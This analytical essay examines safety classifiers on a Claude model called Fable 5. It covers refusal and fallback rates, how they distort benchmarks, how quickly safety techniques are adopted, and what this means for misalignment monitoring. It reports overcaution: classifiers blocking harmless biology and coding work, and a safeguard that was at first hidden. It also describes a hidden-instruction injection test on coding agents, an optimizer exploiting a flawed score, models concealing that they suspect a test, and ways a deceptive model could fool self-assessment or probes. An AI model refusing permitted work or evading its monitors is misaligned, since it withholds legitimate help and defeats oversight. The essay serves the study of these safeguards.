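At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure cannot be compared directly with the 0.05% in the research, which is a share of queries, not sessions. A rate of 0.05% per exchange would interrupt about 5% of sessions if each had 100 exchanges, and a rate of 0.5% would do the same if each had ten.

The average was a poor guide to biology and chemistry, where most requests went to Claude Opus 4.8. thezvi, who considered Fable the best model available, called the range of biology questions that triggered a fallback "sometimes comically" broad. Constantin (2026), in *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, writes that the overblocking became a running joke and that users reported sessions stopping mid-task. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists frequent fallbacks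 and refusals on harmless science questions among the main complaints of longtime Claude users.

The restriction on building frontier AI models caused a different kind of complaint, because Anthropic had hidden it at launch. The company expected the restriction to affect very little traffic, but anyone who got a poor answer about AI development could not tell whether the model had made a mistake or the safeguard had interfered.

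After protests, Anthropic replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible fallback. "We made the wrong tradeoff", a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), adding that users might see more false positives while the company refined the new classifiers. Anthropic's system card describes the original safeguard as a runtime change to the model's capabilities. Early prototypes had caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning.

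Programmers had more trouble from July. US export controls had led Anthropic to suspend Fable, and the classifier it added afterwards also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. According to *False Positives*, an article from the IT news site it-daily, the system sometimes refused to look for unused code without first switching to Opus. People who wrote low-level software in C, C++ and Rust seemed to have the most trouble, and words such as "unsafe" and "hook" could trigger a block. In Rust, "unsafe" is an ordinary keyword that marks code the compiler cannot fully check.

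### How much the later updates helped

Anthropic has since reduced the blocks in several steps:

| Date (2026) | Model | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| July | Fable 5 | More false positives in routine coding |
| August | Fable 5 | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| September | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool |
| November | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 |

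The August update mainly helped people asking everyday questions, such as what a lab result means, and healthcare professionals doing clinical tasks. Fable still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The 85% fall was in the number of fallbacks, so a virologist who asks mostly restricted questions could have noticed little difference.

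Changed rules also explain part of the September improvement. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that the model's cyber safeguards block 60% fewer false positives partly because people may now use it to find software vulnerabilities, though still not to write exploits. Permitting something that used to be forbidden reduces blocks even if the classifier is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. According to Anthropic's system card, Fable 5.1's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

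The November figures come from early testing in three Anthropic products. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If those were the only two categories, an overall fall of 55% implies that about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity.

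Together, the updates would leave biology blocks at about 9% of their launch level (0.15 × 0.60) and cyber blocks at about 16% of their level before Fable 5.1 (0.40 × 0.40). These estimates could be well off because the figures cover different products and kinds of request. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. If so, the classifiers have become better at separating harmful from harmless requests, because a higher threshold alone would have let more harmful requests through.

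OpenAI's system also refuses some harmless requests. In SecureBio's tests, the share of harmless biology requests it refused rose from 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 4.7% for GPT-6 Astra. These figures come from test prompts and include the model's own refusals, so they are a poor guide to how often ordinary ChatGPT users are blocked.

### Why outsiders could not measure Fable 5

Fallbacks also make it hard to measure how good a model is. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, another DeepLearning.AI article, describes independent organisations' tests of Fable 5 in June 2026. Claude Code recorded each switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log but not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model had answered. Most testers used the API, where they got refusals unless they had turned the fallback on.

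Testers therefore had to choose how to score refusals. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, counted the fallback answers as part of Fable's score. Opus answered roughly 8% of the tasks in the firm's main index, and Fable still came first. Vals AI, another testing company, scored Fable both with fallbacks and with every refusal counted as a failure. The choice hardly changed Fable's score on its overall index, which was 75.14% with fallbacks and 74.92% without.

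On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable scored 93.18% with fallbacks to Opus and ranked second. With refusals counted as failures, it scored 55.56% and ranked 94th. The 37.6-point difference consists of questions that Fable's classifiers blocked and Opus then got right, so the classifiers must have blocked at least that share of the test.

Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents, reported that Fable refused about 35% of its tasks. Opus took over some tasks partway through. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable did alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus did some or all of the work. The blocked tasks may have been harder, so the gap doesn't reliably show how much switching to Opus lowered the pass rate. Fable's combined score was 22.0%, below the 24.0% of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

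The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic's retention rule meant the company would keep the foundation's private questions for 30 days.

The public can use the model only with its classifiers on, so only a score measured that way reflects what customers will get. Even that score holds only until the next update.

### How much capability users lost

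Anthropic can make a cleaner comparison, because it can test the same underlying model with and without the safeguards. Its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives these scores in percent:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 95.5 | 95 | 88.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder software problems) | 80.3 | 80 | 69.2 |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 85.0 | 85.0 | 83.4 |
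| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (working through typed commands) | 88.0 | 84.3 | 82.7 |

On the first three tests, users of Fable lost almost no capability. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, 20.9% of Fable's trials triggered a fallback to Opus 4.8, and Fable scored 3.7 points lower than Mythos. If the whole gap came from those trials, Opus did about 18 points worse on them than Mythos would have. Mythos beat Opus by 5.3 points and Fable beat Opus by 1.6, so the safeguards removed about 70% of Mythos's advantage over Opus.

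Anthropic reported no separate Fable score for ProgramBench because the cyber classifiers block the task, which requires a model to rebuild a program from its compiled form.

The next generation showed a similar gap. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a later version of the test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks on which "our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened", in a footnote quoted in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026). The gap may therefore be smaller with the safeguards Fable 5.1 launched with. Chance could also account for some of the gap, since the standard error was about two points for each model.

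### Fallbacks and the alternative of no release

Anthropic argues that a fallback to Opus is a far better experience than a refusal. The fallback raised the GPQA score from 55.56% to 93.18%, which strongly supports this. But many people who use Fable through the API get the fallback only if they or their software supplier turn it on. Fallbacks also help less with long tasks, where a weaker model has to take over half-finished work, and with the hardest problems, which are the main reason to pay for Fable.

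A fallback can also make a system less safe in a way that a refusal does not. According to passages that paddo quotes from Anthropic's system card, Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks measured slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused. In one test, attackers tried to take control of coding agents through hidden instructions. The classifiers sent suspicious requests to a fallback model that was easier to attack, and all the successful attacks were on that model's answers. None of the 2,826 answers that Fable gave itself were compromised.

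Anthropic also argues that the public would not have had Fable without the classifiers, and it still says the safeguards allow it to offer the model to all users. Compared with not having Fable at launch, a biologist lost very little, because Opus 4.8 was already available and Fable's biology answers mostly came from Opus. A novelist or an accountant got a better model weeks or months earlier than they otherwise would have.

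This is a good defence of the broad biology classifier if one accepts Anthropic's judgement that the unguarded model was too dangerous to release. It works less well for the restriction on AI development. Anthropic wrote that it was uncertain how severe the risks of speeding up AI development were, and the need for a safeguard does not explain why the company hid it. The defence also depends on how quickly legitimate users get access by another route. When Fable 5.1 came out in September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, so a vaccine researcher in Kenya could not yet use its biology skills, even for harmless work.

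Anthropic also launched Fable while its classifiers' blocks were still a heavy burden on users. The classifiers' design made it easier to reduce those blocks over the next five months, but the decision to launch with them fits the view that Anthropic needed a safeguard before it could sell the model.

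## How classifiers compare with other safety techniques in speed of adoption

The launch of Claude Fable 5 alone is not enough to determine whether Anthropic chose classifiers because it urgently needed a safeguard or because they were easy to get ready. It helps to compare classifiers with techniques that work differently but were needed just as urgently, and to look at cases where classifiers were needed less urgently.

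### The dates

Most alternatives to classifiers change how the guarded model is trained. Learning from human feedback rewards answers that people rate highly. Constitutional AI replaces many of those ratings with an AI's judgements based on written principles. (Constitutional classifiers also use written rules but do not change the guarded model.) Deliberative alignment teaches a reasoning model a safety policy and trains it to reason about it before answering. Circuit breakers train a model to disrupt its internal activations when it starts to produce harmful text.

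Developers can also filter dangerous text out of the training data or use unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model. Debate and interpretability have broader aims. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, so that people can supervise work they couldn't check alone. Interpretability researchers study a model's activations to work out what it is computing.

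| Technique | First publication | First production use | Default use | Did the authors work for the adopter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | 2017 | January 2021 (OpenAI) | January 2022 | Some did |
| Constitutional AI | 2022 | 2023 (Claude) | 2023 | Yes |
| Filtering of training data | 2021 or earlier | 2023 or earlier (DALL-E 3) | 2023 or earlier | Unknown |
| Unlearning of dangerous knowledge | 2024 or earlier | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
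| Circuit breakers | 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Deliberative alignment | December 2024 | 2024 (OpenAI's o-series) | 2024 | Yes |
| Debate | 2018 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Interpretability: linear probes | 2016 | January 2026 or earlier (Gemini) | 2026 (Claude Fable 5) | No |
| Moderation filters (OpenAI) | August 2022 | Before August 2022 | Unknown | Yes |
| Guard models (Llama Guard) | December 2023 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
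| Constitutional classifiers | January 2025 | May 2025 | May 2025 (public products) | Yes |

"Unknown" means only that no date has been established. A technique with an unknown date could be in wide use, so the missing dates can't show that classifiers were adopted faster.

### Did the modular technique spread faster?

There are good reasons to expect that classifiers were adopted faster than other safety techniques. *Position* (2026), which warns that censors could use the tools of AI alignment, compares three stages at which a developer can control a model. Filtering the training data takes a great deal of computing power, a lot of expertise and access to the whole training process. Controls applied while the model runs take little expertise and at most moderate computing power, and they are easy to modify. Further training of a finished model falls in between.

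Companies faced much the same pressure to adopt each technique. Safety frameworks list refusal training and monitoring together, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that the frameworks do not specify how these general safeguards apply to biological misuse. If a company deployed one technique sooner than another, the technique's design is a likely reason.

The dates don't show a clear advantage for modular techniques such as classifiers. Constitutional classifiers took 111 days from publication to reach Claude Opus 4. Deliberative alignment changes the model's weights, yet OpenAI was already using it in its o-series models when the method was published. The InstructGPT models, also produced by retraining, became the default on the day OpenAI announced them. OpenAI also filtered CBRN material out of the training data for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, a year before Anthropic deployed its new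 classifiers on Opus 4.

In the table, speed of adoption is more closely related to who developed a technique than to whether it leaves the guarded model unchanged. Techniques that a company developed for its own models reached products quickly, whether or not they changed the weights. Researchers outside the largest AI companies did much of the work on unlearning and circuit breakers, and neither technique has a known production date. Linear probes leave the guarded model unchanged, but they began in academic research and took more than nine years to reach Gemini.

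The lag from publication also obscures an advantage of modular safeguards such as classifiers, which can be added after a model is trained. Clifford notes that filtering works only before training. Suppose a developer starts its main training run six months before a release, and its researchers publish a classifier and a data filter 111 days before that release. The classifier can go out with the model, but the filter has to wait for the next one. If that comes six months later, the filter's lag is about 294 days, compared with 111 for the classifier, even if the company wanted both equally and both work equally well.

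This fits what happened with Opus 4. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model was dangerous after it had been trained, when it was too late to filter its training data. Modularity clearly shortens the time between finding a problem and having a safeguard in place, but there is much less evidence that it speeds up the move from published research to a deployed product.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also calls filtering "deceptively difficult", because it is expensive, makes mistakes, can lower the quality of the remaining data, and must handle text in many languages. A developer might therefore hold back because it doubts the results, regardless of how convenient filtering is. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) groups filtering with unlearning, as methods that change a model's weights or training to keep it from having dangerous abilities at all,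 which is a more ambitious goal than blocking an answer.

The two approaches also share tools. According to Clifford, OpenAI removed sexual and violent material from DALL-E 3's training data with the same classifiers that developers build for filters. Some of the work on classifiers has therefore probably helped the filtering of training data.

A technique that combines the two designs would be a better test. In July 2026, Anthropic described on its *Alignment Science Blog* a way to confine dual-use knowledge to separate modules inside a language model, so that the developer can switch them on or off. A company could then give a vetted virologist the biology module and withhold it from everyone else. Today, that requires a classifier with exemptions. If developers adopt this method much faster than ordinary filtering, that will considerably strengthen the case for the design account.

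### Does the same classifier spread more slowly under less pressure?

The clearest evidence comes from comparing models within a single company, where the staff, tools and policies stay the same. Anthropic tied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI reserved its strongest monitoring for GPT-6 Astra rather than the smaller GPT-6 models. Each company applied an available technique to the models it rated risky enough to need it.

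The classifiers in Anthropic's public demonstration of February 2025 covered chemical weapons, so the company had a tested design for that field. But *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment*, a commentary on the launch of Opus 4 that May, quotes a statement from Anthropic's side that the strongest protections then applied only to biology. Jailbreaks that outsiders had demonstrated on chemistry questions were therefore outside their scope. Readiness does not easily explain why Anthropic protected biology before chemistry.

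Computing overhead and false positives could explain part of this. A classifier that needs a fixed amount of computing adds proportionally more overhead to a small, cheap model than to a large one, and covering a second field produces more false positives. But Anthropic accepted a lot of both when it thought the danger was great enough.

Comparisons between companies are much harder to interpret. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a test by the data company Scale AI with 1,849 prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. The leading open-weight model broke the test's rules 44% of the time, while every closed frontier model stayed below 16% and the best two below 1%. The pressure account predicts this pattern, since developers of closed models have generally promised more. But the test scored answers, and a model can refuse because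 of its own training rather than a classifier, so the gap doesn't show which companies run one.

Open-weight developers also have a technical reason to neglect classifiers, because anyone who downloads the model can leave the classifier out. Filtering training data should suit them much better, because it keeps unsafe knowledge out of the weights they release. *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* summarises a paper that O'Brien wrote with researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. The paper found that simple filtering seems to prevent a model from learning unsafe knowledge, with some limitations. Yet O'Brien had seen little about filtering from open-source developers. Filtering has few commitments behind it and has apparently made little headway with these developers, although some could be filtering without announcing it.

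Even closed developers with published frameworks differ in practice, so a framework alone evidently doesn't determine how strict a classifier will be. In June 2026, Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* judged Fable 5's filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model.

The second comparison supports the pressure account more strongly than the first supports the design account. However, the models under the strongest commitments are also the ones their developers consider most dangerous, so a company that had made no commitments might have protected the same models first. Choosing different cases would not solve this problem.

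### How the comparison favours fast techniques

Tables of adoption dates tend to make adoption look fast because they leave out techniques that nobody has adopted yet. In a hypothetical set of five techniques published in January 2023, developers adopt two after six months and one after two years, and the other two are still unused in December 2026. The average lag of the three adopted techniques is one year, but the median lag of all five is two years.

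Uneven coverage makes this worse. People write about constitutional classifiers because they reached a major product, but few people compile the dates for a refusal method that a company tried for a month and dropped.

There are also very few independent cases. Most of the rows with a short lag come from Anthropic or OpenAI, so a publication habit at either company could create the whole pattern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that developers disclose very different amounts about their safeguards. Kramár and colleagues call separate input and output monitors "standard for frontier models", but they cite documents from only two developers, Anthropic and Google.

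### Linear probes: nine years or one

The measured speed of adoption for linear probes depends heavily on the starting date. Researchers introduced them in 2016 to find out what information a network's internal states contain, not to block requests. In 2025, Anthropic researchers studied probes as classifiers for misuse that need little compute. By January 2026, Google had put probes against cyberattacks into the public versions of Gemini. The lag is more than nine years from the first paper and about a year at most from the work on misuse.

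The longer figure is the right measure of how long basic interpretability research takes to become useful, while the shorter one better measures how fast companies move once a technique has a clear use. For probes, that use was doing part of a classifier's work much more cheaply. In Google's tests, the best probes made about as few errors as a language model used as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

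Putting probes into a product still took a lot of engineering. Kramár and colleagues name 15 people, besides the paper's own researchers, who worked on adding them to Gemini. Prompts to Gemini can run to a million tokens, and training probes on very long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The team therefore looked for designs that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones. They found one using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. Of the roughly 2,500 designs AlphaEvolve tried, one had a weighted error of 2.53% after training only on short prompts, compared with 2.38% for a probe trained on long ones.

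That kind of automated search could shorten future lags, but it needs a numerical score to optimize, and that score can be flawed. Kramár and colleagues report that in some early runs on a related task, generating jailbreaks, AlphaEvolve wrote prompts so long that they crashed the server, because the scoring counted a missing response as a success.

Google's adoption is also better evidence of diffusion than Anthropic's, since Google built on another company's published work. Reflection AI has since followed with a probe for its model Beam, which Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. They trained the probe with a variant of a loss that Cunningham and colleagues had published ten months earlier, which gives the highest-scoring tokens the most weight.

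According to Alfano and colleagues, three problems keep probes from wider use:

- Probes alone tend to be less accurate than a language model acting as a classifier.
- Developers usually train them with one label for a whole turn or conversation, so a probe may not learn to tell a harmful request from the harmless refusal that follows it.
- Running a probe at every token requires changes to the software that serves the model.

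Reflection AI split long agent sessions into short chunks and labeled each one separately. Its probe has about 350,000 parameters and keeps a running memory of the session, so its scores can reflect earlier messages. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of the harmless sessions used for calibration, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks. A text monitor based on the much larger Kimi K3 caught 72.7%.

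The probe lost its advantage on 3,217 harmless coding sessions, where it flagged 0.56% and the text monitor, Kimi K3, flagged 0.03%, although Kimi K3 scored whole sessions and the probe scored every token. Alfano and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks that had got past Beam's other safeguards. The probe reduced their estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, but the attackers had no chance to adapt to it. At least one attack still got through for 16 of the 88 harmful goals.

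The probe slowed Beam only slightly. Beam produced 4.8% less text per second with 64 users when the probe shared its hardware, and 0.6% less when the probe had its own processor. These are test results, so they show when the idea spread to another developer, not when it reached a product.

### Self-assessment: in use before publication

Self-assessment, in which Claude rates each conversation after it answers, has a negative lag. Anthropic began using it in June 2026 and published the method on 16 October, so the lag is minus 108 to minus 137 days, depending on the day in June.

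A model rating its own conversation catches 78% of what a stronger classifier flags, at a 1% false-positive rate. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and keeps that work in memory, so it only has to read a short instruction and generate a few tokens of answer. Zhang and colleagues expect the ratings to improve as the models do, since each model judges its own conversations.

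The method isn't entirely new, since Zhang and colleagues cite earlier papers on models that monitor themselves, the oldest from 2024. If that paper is the starting point, the lag from research to deployment is about two years, and Anthropic adopted other people's ideas as well as its own.

It is also debatable whether June counts as production use, which this comparison defines as affecting what users receive. A rating that only sends a conversation to a reviewer doesn't change the answer the user receives. It affects users later, when Anthropic bans an account or uses the results to improve a blocking classifier. The date of the first such action is unknown.

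Self-assessment slightly weakens the explanation based on design, because Anthropic could adopt it quickly even though it isn't a separate model and can't be moved unchanged to another company's product. It needed no retraining and added almost nothing to the cost of an answer. For fast adoption, low cost and being easy to add after training may matter more than strict separation from the guarded model.

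### What this implies for research on misalignment

Classifiers against misuse had two advantages that misalignment research mostly lacks. Developers could write down what content was forbidden, and the harm came from a user, so they had no reason to expect the guarded model to hide it.

On an optimistic reading, these differences are already shrinking, because some misaligned behaviour produces a measurable signal. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a clear internal signal when models reward hack, or cheat at a task to earn a high score. Goodfire built probes that detect the signal as it happens. Developers now have the software to read activations in live systems, so a probe for cheating could follow the same route to deployment as probes for cyberattacks. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) reports that OpenAI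 already uses activation probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring for misalignment.

Written standards also exist, at least in part. Anthropic uses an automated assessment to check its models against its published constitution. Interpretability research can now be useful before it is published. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that turns activations into readable text. Anthropic published the paper on 7 May 2026, but had already used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before the model's release in February. The tool revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested and didn't say so. The audit applied new research to a real release, though it wasn't production use, because an audit informs the developer without directly changing what users receive.

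A sceptical reading of the classifiers' rapid adoption starts with how quickly developers can measure progress against misuse. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its automated red-teaming system had matched or beaten the best human submission on all 24 combinations of eight forbidden biology questions and three generations of classifier. The system took one to two days, while the human bounty programmes took weeks or months. The result shows weaknesses in the classifiers, but it also gives their developers a steady supply of failures to learn from. The system works because a grader can check whether an answer contains the forbidden information. A grader has much less to go on when judging whether a model has followed a constitution that asks it to be honest.

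The model may also be the adversary. Self-assessment is a reasonable way to catch a user who wants a weapon, because Claude has no obvious reason to protect that user, but it is a poor way to catch Claude deceiving its developer, because a deceptive model could give itself a good rating. The 78% detection rate doesn't measure how well self-assessment works in that case. Probes don't depend on the model's own report, but Alfano and colleagues leave open whether they would still work against a model that tries to evade them, especially if developers also use the probe's scores in training. Training could then teach the model to behave well, or to behave badly without triggering the probe.

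Some safeguards against misuse might make misalignment worse. *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident* (simeon_c, 2026) argues that training a model to resist every attempt at misuse embeds values so deeply that the model may act against legitimate users when a task comes near a forbidden subject. The argument is speculative because it rests on one incident and an analogy with human trauma. If it is right, it favours classifiers, which can block an answer without changing the guarded model's values.

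The sceptical reading is more convincing for deception. The optimistic one is more convincing for reward hacking in tasks such as programming, where a developer can often check afterwards whether the model cheated. Researchers who want their work adopted could start with failures that can be checked this way and build monitors that can be added to a finished model. But if pressure mattered more than design in the adoption of classifiers, a good monitor won't be enough to get adopted. Anthropic had a classifier for chemical weapons in February 2025, but when it launched Opus 4 three months later, its strongest protections covered only biology.
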